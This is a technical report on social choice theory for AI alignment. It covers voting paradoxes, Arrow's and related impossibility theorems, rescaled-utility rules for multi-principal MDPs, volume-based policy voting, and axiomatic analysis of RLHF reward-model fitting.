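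The Borda count violates only **IIA**. Suppose the family adds gardening to the list of jobs. Alice ranks them cooking, cleaning, repairs, gardening, while Bob and Carla both rank them cleaning, cooking, repairs, gardening. With one point for each job ranked below, cleaning has 8 points and cooking has 7. If Alice moves cleaning to the bottom of her list, its score falls to 6 and cooking wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. The family's comparison of cooking and cleaning therefore depends on opinions about repairs and gardening.

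### Strategic voting

Alice could make that change even if her preferences hadn't changed. If her honest ranking leads to cleaning, she can get cooking instead by falsely ranking cleaning last of the four jobs. A voting rule is *manipulable* if, in some profile, someone can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

Bob and Carla can retaliate by pretending that cooking is the worst. Cooking then has 3 points, cleaning 6, repairs 6 and gardening 3. If a coin flip breaks the tie, the family might end up with repairs, although all three prefer both cooking and cleaning. When critics raised strategic voting, Borda is said to have answered that his method was meant for honest people.

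Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that many other rules share this problem with Borda's method. Any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance is either manipulable or dictatorial if it accepts all rankings and at least three options can win. A rule is dictatorial if the same person's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

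The theorem follows from Arrow's. Any rule that nobody can manipulate can be used to build a group ranking. The ranking places x above y if x wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with each voter's order between them unchanged. This ranking meets IIA and weak Pareto, so by Arrow's theorem it must have a dictator, who also dictates the winner under the original rule.

The ways to avoid this problem are similar too. If preferences are single-peaked, the family can choose the median of everyone's favourite temperatures. Bob can move the median only by claiming a favourite on the other side of it, which moves it further from what he wants. The robot can also pick a person at random and do that person's favourite job. Nobody then gains by lying, but the robot may choose a job that the other two hate.

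Being manipulable is a weaker defect than it may sound, because the theorem guarantees only that somebody could gain by lying in at least one profile. Alice also has to know roughly how the others will vote, and as the retaliation shows, a misjudged lie can leave her with repairs.

### Unanimity against individual rights

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the Pareto condition can conflict with even a small amount of personal freedom. His condition of *minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each have some pair of options for which the group must prefer whichever option that person prefers. The two options might differ only in whether Alice sleeps on her back or on her side. No rule that satisfies minimal liberalism, unrestricted domain and weak Pareto can always avoid cycles of strict preference.

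The result doesn't assume IIA, so the Borda count can't avoid it by violating IIA. Arrow's theorem also requires the group preference to be transitive, while this result requires only that it have no cycles, which is a weaker condition.

Sen's example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Either one of them reads it or nobody does.

- Prude would most like nobody to read it, and would rather read it himself than have Lewd enjoy it.
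- Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

If each person decides whether he himself reads the book, the group must prefer "Lewd reads" to "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" to "Prude reads". But both people prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so weak Pareto requires the group to prefer it too, and the group's preferences form a cycle.

The conflict arises because Prude and Lewd both have preferences about what the other reads. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people respecting each other's personal choices, and also considered limiting the Pareto condition. Several critics objected instead to Sen's account of rights, arguing that a right includes the freedom to trade it away, so Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promises not to.

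The order of events can also matter. If Prude has the first chance to take the book, he can foresee that leaving it means Lewd will read it. He then has reason to take it himself, which leads to the outcome both prefer to "Lewd reads". This depends on Prude looking ahead, as the voters had to in the previous section's series of votes.

### The dispute over IIA

Arrow responded to the theorem in 1950 by keeping IIA and giving up unrestricted domain. He concluded that a satisfactory rule is possible only if people's values are known in advance to be similar enough. Writers on voting more often give up IIA, because they usually can't choose the electorate's opinions and don't want cycles or a dictator. The common ranked voting methods, including the Borda count and instant-runoff voting, already violate IIA.

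One argument against IIA is that the alternatives it excludes are often relevant. When comparing Al Gore with George W. Bush in the 2000 American presidential election, it seems right to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gerry Mackie's objection that IIA also requires ignoring what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. A voter who ranks Gore first, Nader second and Bush last has arguably given some evidence of a stronger preference for Gore over Bush than a voter who ranks Gore immediately above Bush.

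Judgements of fairness can also depend on other options. In an example by Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on how they would feel about swapping baskets. Whatever their tastes in fruit, Ann would favour moving an apple and an orange from Bob's basket to hers, and Bob would oppose it. Yet depending on those tastes, the division may be free of envy only before the transfer or only after it. A rule that favours the envy-free division therefore violates IIA, because its ranking of the two divisions depends on how Ann and Bob feel about the swapped baskets, which count as a third and a fourth option.

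Ian Little made a more basic objection in 1952. He saw no reason why, if people's tastes change, the new group ranking should resemble the old one in any particular way. A planner who knows what everyone wants has only one profile to deal with. The objection is weaker when decisions themselves change preferences, as in the social choice MDPs of the previous section. Each state in those MDPs is a profile, so a single policy has to choose in many profiles, and it matters whether those choices are consistent with each other.

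Defenders of IIA can point out that without it, adding an unpopular option may change the result. Arrow gave an example with four candidates under the Borda count. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 7 points, and z comes second with 5. If y withdraws and the voters keep the other candidates in the same order, x and z tie at 4 points each. Someone who wants x to win therefore has a reason to nominate y, even though all three voters rank y below x.

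This example changes the list of available candidates but keeps the voters' rankings the same, so strictly speaking it doesn't test IIA. If the club used the original Borda ranking and crossed out y, x would still win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a long debate over whether Arrow confused IIA with the condition this example tests. The example still shows a real drawback of Borda's method for any group that has to decide which options to list.

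Arrow's other arguments concern which preferences ought to count. One is that society can't observe preferences over options it can't choose. Another, which Arrow presented as a personal value judgement, is that people have no claim based on wishes nobody can satisfy. Suppose a community has agreed to give wine-lovers more wine and less bread than other people, and then all the wine is lost. Arrow thought the wine-lovers' taste for it should not entitle them to extra bread. Neither argument applies to Nader's case, since Nader was available and voters' opinions of him were as easy to observe as their opinions of Gore.

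The most practical defence of IIA concerns strategic voting. Iain McLean argues that dropping IIA leads to "gross manipulability", and Alice's trick with the Borda count worked because her ranking of cleaning against two other jobs affected whether it beat cooking. But the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem weakens this defence, because even if the family kept IIA, they could not have a rule that is both fair and safe from manipulation unless they accepted some other restriction.

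IIA is therefore most worth keeping when someone can manipulate the list of options or the ballots. A group can also keep a version of it by collecting more information than rankings. Suppose each voter grades every option as good, acceptable or poor, and the group ranks the options by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, at least three, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged the possibility in a 2012 interview. The method depends on voters using the grades in the same way. If Alice's "acceptable" may be Bob's "good", the grades carry no more usable information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility theorem applies. Numerical utilities have a similar problem if nobody can compare one person's scale with another's.

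### A majority cycle among policies

None of these difficulties disappears when the options are policies and every principal has a well-behaved reward function. Consider an MDP with a starting state in which the robot has three actions: cook, clean and repair. Each action leads with certainty to its own outcome, after which nothing more happens. There are three deterministic policies, one for each action, with these values:

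| Policy | Alice | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Repair | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All three people have Markov rewards and meet the expected-utility axioms. They agree about what each action will do. There is only one step, so their patience makes no difference. Yet these values produce the rankings in Condorcet's example, so majority preferences form a cycle.

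So no reward function can make the robot's objective agree with the majority. The group's value for cooking would have to be higher than its value for cleaning, cleaning higher than repairs, and repairs higher than cooking.

Randomised policies don't help. Every mixture of the three actions gives the three people a total expected value of 3, and for each mixture there is another that two of them prefer. For example, choosing each action with probability 1/3 gives everyone an expected value of 1. But a policy that cooks with probability 0.3, cleans with probability 0.6 and repairs with probability 0.1 gives Alice 1.2, Bob 1.3 and Carla 0.5, so Alice and Bob would outvote Carla.

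Arrow's theorem constrains any method of combining rankings that might replace majority rule. The domain is as unrestricted here as in an election, because the rewards can be chosen to give each person any of the 13 possible rankings of the three deterministic policies.

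## Independence of irrelevant alternatives when the options are policies

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, but a reward function also gives each policy a value. If Alice values three policies at 10, 9 and 0, she barely minds which of the first two the robot follows, and a rule that uses her values could take this into account. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains unless the rule can also compare one person's values with another's. Arrow ruled out such comparisons because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

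Restated for values, IIA requires the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on the principals' values for x and y. Without interpersonal comparison, the ranking must also stay the same when we rescale each person's values separately, from V to aV + b with a > 0. Alice's values of 10 for x and 9 for y can become 10 and −1,000, or any other two numbers with x ahead, so the rule can use only the fact that she prefers x. The same is true of Bob and Carla, so the rule can use only rankings, and Arrow's proof applies. Hall and colleagues state the result for three or more options and add a continuity condition, which protects the group's ranking from small errors in the values. The only rules that meet all of these conditions copy one principal's values.

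A third option, z, would reveal how strong Alice's preference between x and y is. On every scale, her value increases nine times as much from z to y as from y to x. But IIA doesn't allow the rule to use her value for z when it ranks x and y.

A robot can also choose among policies at random. People who meet the expected-utility axioms can't rank the resulting lotteries in just any order, so the domain of preferences is smaller than Arrow's, but the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that the impossibility still holds. *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (Schmeidler and Kalai, 1977) proves this with an extra continuity axiom and reports that the conjecture fails without it. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) reports that the proof covers four or more alternatives and that, as Hylland pointed out in 1980, it doesn't need continuity.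 As stated, the two claims about continuity conflict, perhaps because versions of the theorem differ in whether the rule combines utilities or the preferences behind them.

Brandl and Brandt also found that, with expected-utility preferences, a rule that treats everyone alike can meet Arrow's conditions only if each person sorts the options into good and bad and is indifferent within each group. The rule is then approval voting, in which the option that the most people call good wins. Alice's values of 10, 9 and 0 don't fit that pattern.

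They get further by giving up transitivity. Their rule compares two lotteries by how likely each is to produce the better option when one option is drawn from each and a randomly chosen principal judges between them. In the cycle of cooking, cleaning and repairs, an even mixture of the three jobs then ties with every other mixture, so no other mixture beats it. Two of the three people preferred some other mixture to it in the previous section because they compared mixtures by expected value, whereas here they must compare them by how often one beats the other. Alice would then be indifferent between y and an even gamble on x and z, although the gamble is worth 5 to her and y is worth 9. Principals with reward functions don't have such preferences.

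### Separating IIA from menu independence

In Arrow's own Borda example, a candidate withdrew and the voters' rankings stayed the same, so the example didn't strictly test IIA. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give the condition that it does test a name of its own. They call the options available now the *menu*, and treat it as part of a larger set of conceivable options. They then ask for five things:

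- **Rationality.** The group's preferences over lotteries on the menu meet the expected-utility axioms.
- **Strong Pareto.** This is the condition from before, with Pareto indifference included.
- **Anonymity.** If principals exchange preferences with each other, the group's preferences stay the same.
- **IIA.** The group's preferences over the menu don't depend on what anyone thinks of options outside it.
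- **Menu independence.** Removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the group ranks the rest.

No aggregation rule meets all five. This IIA is weaker than the pairwise version in the previous section, because on a menu of x, y and z the rule may use opinions about z to rank x and y. Adding menu independence prevents this, because the ranking of x and y must then stay the same when the menu shrinks to x and y, where IIA excludes opinions about z. Sen showed in 1993 that the pairwise version leads to an impossibility even without menu independence.

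Peitler and Schlag reject both conditions as they stand. They argue against IIA with an example by Pearce. Four kindergarten children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. A fifth prefers y because only y would cure the child's fatal illness. The rankings alone seem to favour x. We can express how little each of the four gains from x by comparing the extra toy with what they would lose in a conceivable situation where they were the one to die. IIA forbids this comparison if that situation isn't on the menu.

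The example supports Sen's remedy at least as well as it supports rejecting IIA. Anyone can judge directly that losing a life is worse than losing a toy, whoever suffers the loss. That judgement is an interpersonal comparison, and a rule that includes it can choose y without using information about options outside the menu.

They argue against menu independence with Sen's story of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. One could reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options, so the guest's preferences never changed. But then a designer could make any behaviour look consistent by redescribing the options whenever the menu changes.

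### Adding up rescaled values

Peitler and Schlag's two solutions each weaken one of these conditions and keep the other four. Both use the idea of a *comparable* option. An option is comparable to a set of others if each principal is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, where the lottery may differ between principals. Equivalently, each principal values the option no more than their best option in the set and no less than their worst.

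The first solution weakens menu independence so that it covers only the removal of options comparable to those that remain. Only one rule then meets all five conditions. It rescales each principal's values so that their worst option on the menu gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds up the rescaled values for each option. A principal who is indifferent between all the options adds 0 to every option's total. Peitler and Schlag call this rule *menu-contingent utilitarianism*.

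In the second, menu independence is kept and IIA is weakened slightly. Opinions about options outside the menu still can't matter if those options are comparable to the rest, but they can if those options extend someone's range of utilities. The unique rule is *setting-contingent utilitarianism*, which adds up people's utilities after scaling each person's to 0 at their worst conceivable option and 1 at their best. Economists call sums of this kind *relative utilitarianism*.

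The reasoning for the first rule is easy to follow with Alice and Bob:

1. Rationality and Pareto indifference imply that the group maximises some weighted sum of their values, by Harsanyi's theorem, which the report takes up later.
2. Add two options to the menu. One is as good for Alice as her best option and as bad for Bob as his worst, and the other is the reverse. Their rescaled values are (1,0) and (0,1). Neither option extends anyone's range, so the ranking of the old options stays the same.
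3. Exchanging Alice's and Bob's preferences has the same effect as exchanging the names of the two new options. Anonymity says that the first exchange makes no difference, and the other conditions imply that names make none either. So the group is indifferent between (1,0) and (0,1), and the two weights are equal.
4. Remove the new options, which again changes nothing.

If no such options exist outside the menu, IIA allows us to imagine different preferences over the outside options, under which such options do exist. For n principals, the theorems assume at least 2n + 4 conceivable options, which is 10 for Alice, Bob and Carla. With fewer than 2n + 1 options, other rules also meet the conditions.

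Each condition rules out some ways of combining preferences. Without anonymity, the group could give the rescaled values any positive weights. Without rationality, the group could rank options by the lowest rescaled value that anyone gets, using the second lowest to break ties.

Dhillon and Mertens, who characterised relative utilitarianism in 1999, use a still weaker form of IIA. It excludes only opinions about *redundant* options, meaning those that every principal finds exactly as good as the same lottery over the other options. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends this to decisions under uncertainty. It objects to full IIA because that condition prevents a society's ranking from depending on how strong its members' preferences are. But Peitler and Schlag show that equal weights no longer follow from their own conditions if "comparable" is replaced with "redundant",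 so Dhillon and Mertens need other axioms to get them.

Hall and colleagues describe a different way to relax IIA, in which the ranking may also depend on one fixed benchmark. This again leads to ranking policies by the product of the principals' gains over the benchmark, but the group's preferences are then no longer rational. Suppose one policy gives Alice and Bob gains of (1,0) and another gives (0,1). Each has a product of 0, but a coin flip between them gives expected gains of (0.5,0.5), with a product of 0.25. The group would strictly prefer the coin flip to both of its possible results, which violates the independence axiom.

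### A third policy reverses the ranking of two others

In an MDP, the menu is the set of policies the robot can follow. It grows when the robot gains a new action and shrinks when somebody forbids one. Under the menu-contingent rule, a new policy can change the ranking of the old ones only if at least one principal likes it more than every old policy or less than every old policy. A random mixture of old policies never changes the ranking, because its value to each principal lies between the values of the policies it mixes.

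Suppose Alice and Bob both value policies x, y and z at 10, 9 and 0, and Carla values them at 0, 5 and 10.

| Policy | Alice | Bob | Carla | Rescaled sum with z available | Rescaled sum without z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| y | 9 | 9 | 5 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.3 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | – |

When z is available, y beats x. If the robot loses the ability to do z, x beats y, even though z was the worst of the three by this measure and nobody's preferences have changed. With z available, Alice's and Bob's preferences for x over y count for 0.1 each, and Carla's opposite preference counts for 0.5. Without z, each person's preference counts for 1.

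On a menu of two options, the menu-contingent rule is therefore majority voting. In Pearce's example, it would choose x by four votes to one, and the fifth child would die. The setting-contingent rule would choose y, which scores almost 5, over x, which scores 4.

A robot that applies the menu-contingent rule again at each step can also abandon its own plan. Suppose the robot first chooses between doing z and moving to a second state, where only x and y are possible. At the start, y has the highest sum, so the robot moves to the second state, planning to do y. Because z is no longer available there, the robot rescales the values over x and y and does x instead.

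Fixing the 0 and the 1 at the start prevents this, as does the setting-contingent rule. Peitler and Schlag recommend that rule for policymakers, who often face a series of yes-or-no decisions and should make them consistently. They prefer the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where nobody should be able to claim more by pointing to deals the other side would never accept.

The setting-contingent rule has the opposite weakness. Suppose z is conceivable but not available. If Alice and Bob come to value it at 8 instead of 0, their range shrinks to 2, and each gives y a rescaled value of 0.5. Now x scores 2 and y scores 1.5, so their change of mind about an unavailable policy has decided between two available ones. Alice and Bob could get the same result by lying about z. Hall and colleagues object to rescaled sums for this reason. The menu-contingent rule can be manipulated in a different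 way, since Carla, who prefers y to x, gains from getting z onto the menu.

Somebody also has to decide which policies are conceivable. A household robot could presumably burn the house down. If Alice values that outcome at −990 and Bob at 0, her preference for x over y counts for 0.001 and his for 0.1. The person with the most to lose in a disaster therefore has the least say in everyday matters. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case can justify almost any choice, but their theorems don't determine which options are conceivable.

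One advantage for a designer is that the rule takes little computation. Finding each principal's best and worst values means solving two ordinary planning problems. If the principals share a discount factor, the designer can divide each principal's reward by the difference between those two values, add the results, and solve one more planning problem with a single Markov reward. With three principals, that makes seven planning problems.

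The argument that only the rescaled sum meets the conditions is weaker in an MDP. Peitler and Schlag assume that people can have any expected-utility preferences over the conceivable options. With four states and two actions in each, there are 16 deterministic policies, but eight rewards determine all their values, so many combinations of preferences can't occur. The rescaled sum still meets the conditions, but other rules might too.

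### Measuring ranks by volume

Alamdari and colleagues return to rankings of policies, but they count policies in a way that preserves some information about strength of preference. They work with the polytope of discounted time shares behind the Pareto frontier, the *state-action occupancy polytope*. A policy's share for state s and action a is:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × Pr(the robot is in s and does a at step t)

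The sum runs over all steps from t = 0 onward, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The other constraints keep the shares consistent with the transition probabilities. The total share for a state must equal (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the share that flows in from all states and actions. Any point that meets these constraints corresponds to a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability d(s,a) divided by the total share for s.

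A policy's rank for Alice is again the share of the polytope's volume filled by policies she likes less. If the only state offers the actions x, y and z from the flip example, the polytope is a triangle with the three pure policies at its corners. The policies Alice likes more than y form a thin triangle with corners at x, y and the point a tenth of the way from x to z. This thin triangle takes up a tenth of the whole area, so y has rank 0.9 for her.

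The *Borda count* then adds up these ranks across people. Under *α-approval*, each person approves of every policy with a rank of at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. When α is 1, people approve only of policies that are optimal for them, so α-approval becomes plurality voting.

Moulin's *proportional veto core* protects groups in proportion to their size. A third of the principals can block a policy if they all prefer the policies in slightly more than two thirds of the volume to it, while two thirds of the principals need to agree on only slightly more than one third. To find a policy that no group can block, the algorithm has each principal in turn remove the policies they like least among those left. With three principals, each removes about a third of the original volume.

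Finally, a policy is *q-quantile fair* if its rank is at least q for everyone. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always reaches 1/e, about 37 per cent, for any number of principals, however much they disagree. The polytope's centre of mass is such a policy. Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a d-dimensional convex body leaves at least (d/(d + 1))ᵈ of the volume on each side. This fraction is 4/9 for a triangle and never falls below 1/e in any dimension.

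They also claim that the bound is exact, and illustrate it with a single state in which each principal wants a different action. With three actions and three principals, an even mixture gives each principal a rank of 5/9 in that example, which is better than the bound. The claim is still correct, because if each principal instead objects to a different action, no policy gives all three a rank above 4/9.

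The centre of mass does not depend on what the principals want, so it may be far from the best policy. Alamdari and colleagues therefore look for the highest q that some policy can achieve. They adjust q repeatedly, each time using a linear program to check whether some policy gives everyone the required value. Several policies may achieve the highest q, and the algorithm can then pick one with the largest sum of returns. This makes the result efficient, but the choice again depends on a sum of returns.

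### Hard votes and a warehouse experiment

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for quantile fairness and the veto core, given a method for estimating volumes. Finding the plurality winner is much harder. To prove this, Alamdari and colleagues start from a graph and turn each vertex into a principal and each edge into a state. In that state, the robot can please only one of the two principals whom the edge connects. A policy can then be optimal for several principals only if no edge connects any two of them, so finding the plurality winner means finding the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. This problem is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 1/n^(1/2−ε) of the largest possible number of votes from n principals, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1.

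Finding an α-approval winner is also NP-hard for any α above 7/8. It is easy for α up to 1/e, since everyone can then approve of the same policy, and neither result covers the values in between. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding a Borda winner is NP-hard too, but this is an open question. A q-quantile fair policy has at least a share q of the best possible Borda score, so a policy with at least about 37 per cent of that score can be found in polynomial time. In practice, Alamdari and colleagues use integer programs, and all their voting rules ran in less than ten minutes on problems with 243 states, 6 actions and 10 principals.

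Those problems concern five warehouses, each of which is normal, risky or in the middle of an incident. At each step the robot can monitor at most one warehouse, which returns it to normal. An unmonitored warehouse gets worse with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Each principal cares about certain warehouses and bears a penalty of 100 to 250 for an incident there, multiplied by a random personal scale. The experimenters estimated each principal's ranks from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over 10 random instances.

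To compare the rules, they rescaled everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1 and computed the Gini index, which measures inequality (lower is better), and the *Nash welfare*, which is the geometric mean of the returns (higher is better).

| Rule | Gini, 5 principals with one warehouse each | Nash welfare, same setting | Gini, 10 principals with random sets of warehouses | Nash welfare, same setting |
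|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Highest quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The highest-quantile rule gave the most equal results in both settings, and the Borda count did about as well or slightly better on Nash welfare. The plain sum gave one principal almost no weight. But it added raw returns, and the principals' scales ranged from 0.25 up to the number of principals, so one principal's penalties could be 20 or 40 times another's. The experiment confirms that raw sums are sensitive to scale, but it doesn't compare voting by volume with a rescaled sum, which would have removed the same distortion with much less computation.

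### Volume also depends on the available policies

The flip also happens under voting by volume. In the triangle with corners x, y and z, the three policies have ranks of 1, 0.9 and 0 for Alice and Bob, and 0, 0.5 and 1 for Carla. These are the rescaled values in the earlier table, so the Borda scores are again 2, 2.3 and 1, and no mixture scores higher than y.

If z disappears, the triangle shrinks to the line from x to y. Alice and Bob prefer x to every other policy on the line, and Carla prefers y. The scores become 2 for x and 1 for y, so x wins. Removing z also changes the outcome under quantile fairness. The highest-quantile policy chooses y about 85 per cent of the time and z otherwise when z is available, but chooses x half the time when it isn't.

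Rankings based on volume can also change when every principal's range stays the same. Suppose the robot can carry out x in seven interchangeable ways, say by routes of equal length. The values are unchanged, so the rescaled sums still rank y above x. But each extra route adds a dimension to the polytope and more volume near x. The rank of y falls to about 0.48 for Alice and Bob and rises to 0.99 for Carla, for a total of 1.95, while x still scores 2, so the group's volume-based ranking of x and y flips because the designer listed seven routes instead of one.

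A designer could measure all volumes over a fixed set of conceivable policies, including those the robot can't currently follow. The ranking of x and y would then stay the same if z became unavailable, as it does under the setting-contingent rule. But the ranking would still depend on people's opinions of unavailable policies and on how finely the designer had divided the robot's actions.

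## Reward models fitted to many people's comparisons

Voting by volume needs a reward function for each principal, which developers of language models rarely have. Instead, they show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a *reward model*, a function that scores every response, to a large pool of these choices. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

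The annotators who make the comparisons often disagree, but the developer fits a single reward model to all their choices. The fitting procedure is therefore an aggregation rule with the annotators as principals. It takes in their preferences and returns one group ranking by score.

Developers usually fit reward models using the Bradley-Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so equal scores give a probability of 1/2 and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. The developer finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Equivalently, the developer minimises the total loss, where each choice of a over b adds ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

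Fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons treats their disagreement as noise around one set of correct scores. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, object that annotators may disagree because they hold different values. The researchers therefore judge the method by the conditions it meets, as they would a voting rule.

### Free scores give the Borda count

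Suppose that every annotator compares every pair and that the reward model can give each response any score at all. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives one equation for each response a:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ (share of annotators who prefer a to b)

Both sums run over all other responses b. The right side is a's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The left side grows with r(a), so a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Ge and colleagues credit this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

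With free scores, then, Bradley-Terry fitting meets the Pareto condition and violates IIA, just as the Borda count does.

It also violates *pairwise majority consistency* (PMC), which requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. Suppose three annotators rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. The majority's ranking is a, b, c, but the Borda scores are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c, so the fit puts b first.

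### A unanimous preference reversed

A real reward model must score responses that nobody has compared, so it can't store a separate score for each. Ge and colleagues describe each response by a list of numbers, its *features*, and restrict the reward to a weighted sum of them. They assume each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features, with their own weights. A ranking is *feasible* if some set of weights produces it without ties. The Pareto condition stays the same, but PMC now applies only when the majority's ranking is feasible.

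They prove that a broad class of loss-based rules fails both conditions, even when every annotator gives a complete ranking. The result applies when the loss is lower at some score difference than at zero, and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. This includes Bradley-Terry fitting and the hinge and exponential losses common in machine learning.

We can follow their construction with two features, length and accuracy. Alice and Bob give both features a weight of 1. Carla gives length a weight of −1 and ignores accuracy. They begin with three responses:

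| Response | Length | Accuracy | Score for Alice and Bob | Score for Carla | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotators split two to one on every pair, so fitting any one pair alone would give a score difference of ln 2, about 0.69. The three differences can't all be ln 2, because the difference between a and c is the sum of the other two. The best fit spaces the scores evenly, and only weights of about 0.47 for length and 0 for accuracy produce it.

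Now suppose we add a near-copy of each response. Each copy is shorter than its original by 0.01, and the copy of c, called c′, is also more accurate by 0.02. All three people prefer c′ to c, Carla because it is shorter and the others because it is more accurate. But the copies barely change the fitted weights, which become about 0.46 on length and 0.02 on accuracy. The reward of c′ is therefore about −0.004, which is below c's reward of 0.

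This violates the Pareto condition. It also violates PMC, because Alice and Bob form a majority and share the same feasible ranking, but the fit returns a different one.

The published version of the proof mistakenly places c′ where an annotator with weights of (1, 1) would rank it below c, but a larger weight on the second feature fixes the error.

The fit misranks c and its near-identical copy, which differ by only 0.004. It would have ranked them correctly if they had differed ten times as much. But because a linear reward applies the same weights everywhere, the error also affects responses that differ much more. A response that is shorter than c by 1 and more accurate by 2 is better for all three people by a full point, but the fitted model scores it about 0.41 lower than c. A language model trained on this reward would learn to give up accuracy for length in cases where every annotator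 wants the opposite.

The Pareto condition fails because the reward model is linear. If the scores were unconstrained, the same complete data would give the Borda ranking, which respects unanimity. Replacing the convex loss is not enough to fix this. Ge and colleagues also consider a linear version of the Kemeny voting rule, which chooses the feasible ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. This rule meets PMC but still fails the Pareto condition.

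Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score difference in either direction produces a high loss, which keeps the weights small. The fitted weights then mostly reflect comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features. The one comparison on which everybody agrees has almost no influence if its two responses are nearly the same.

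### A rule that meets both conditions

One possible repair is to count only which response the majority prefers in each pair. Ge and colleagues show that minimising a loss on these majority preferences satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC). But they prove that every linear rule using only majority preferences fails the Pareto condition.

In the proof, one response beats each of the eight others by majority, but its features ensure that any linear reward scores some other response higher. Whichever response that is, there is a set of five annotators who produce the same majorities and all prefer the majority winner to that response. A rule that uses only majorities cannot detect this unanimous preference.

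Their own rule, *leximax Copeland subject to PO* (Pareto optimality), also uses unanimous preferences. A response's Copeland score is the number of others it beats by majority. The rule considers only feasible rankings that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that such a ranking can put first, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills each later place in the same way. Checking whether a response can take a given place requires solving a small linear program, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses.

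This rule meets the Pareto condition and PMC. It also ranks a response first if a majority of annotators do, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. However, even if the rule produces the same ranking for two separate groups of annotators, it can produce a different one when the groups are pooled.

In the example, the rule returns Alice and Bob's ranking, as PMC requires, so Carla has no influence. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable here, because the reward must switch from one group's weights to the other's when a group's share passes one half. In many applications, a developer might prefer a compromise between the two.

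The score differences also can't guide a choice between a safe option and a policy that involves chance, because the rule determines only a ranking, and any weights that produce that ranking will do.

### Larger models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether developers can keep loss-based training and still meet the Pareto condition. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters, so unanimity is more common than among hundreds of annotators. Each voter still ranks responses by a weighted sum of features, but the reward model may be more flexible.

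Making the reward model more flexible doesn't solve the problem if its flexibility is fixed in advance. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, one can construct data on which Bradley-Terry fitting fails both the Pareto condition and PMC, using only two features and three voters. Fitting also provably fails the Pareto condition on some data for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable bounds on the parameters. Because the data are chosen after the model is fixed, these results don't show that a large model will fail on a given dataset.

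The positive result again assumes linear rewards but uses different data. Each comparison has a vector x of feature differences between the two responses. The direction of x determines which voters prefer which response, and its length affects how strongly the comparison counts in the loss. Suppose these vectors cover all directions evenly and have equal length. Then any loss that is convex, differentiable, never decreasing, bounded below and increasing at zero meets the Pareto condition, provided at least two voters have reward weights that point in different directions. The guarantee covers every possible direction of x, including those that would be missing from an ordinary dataset.

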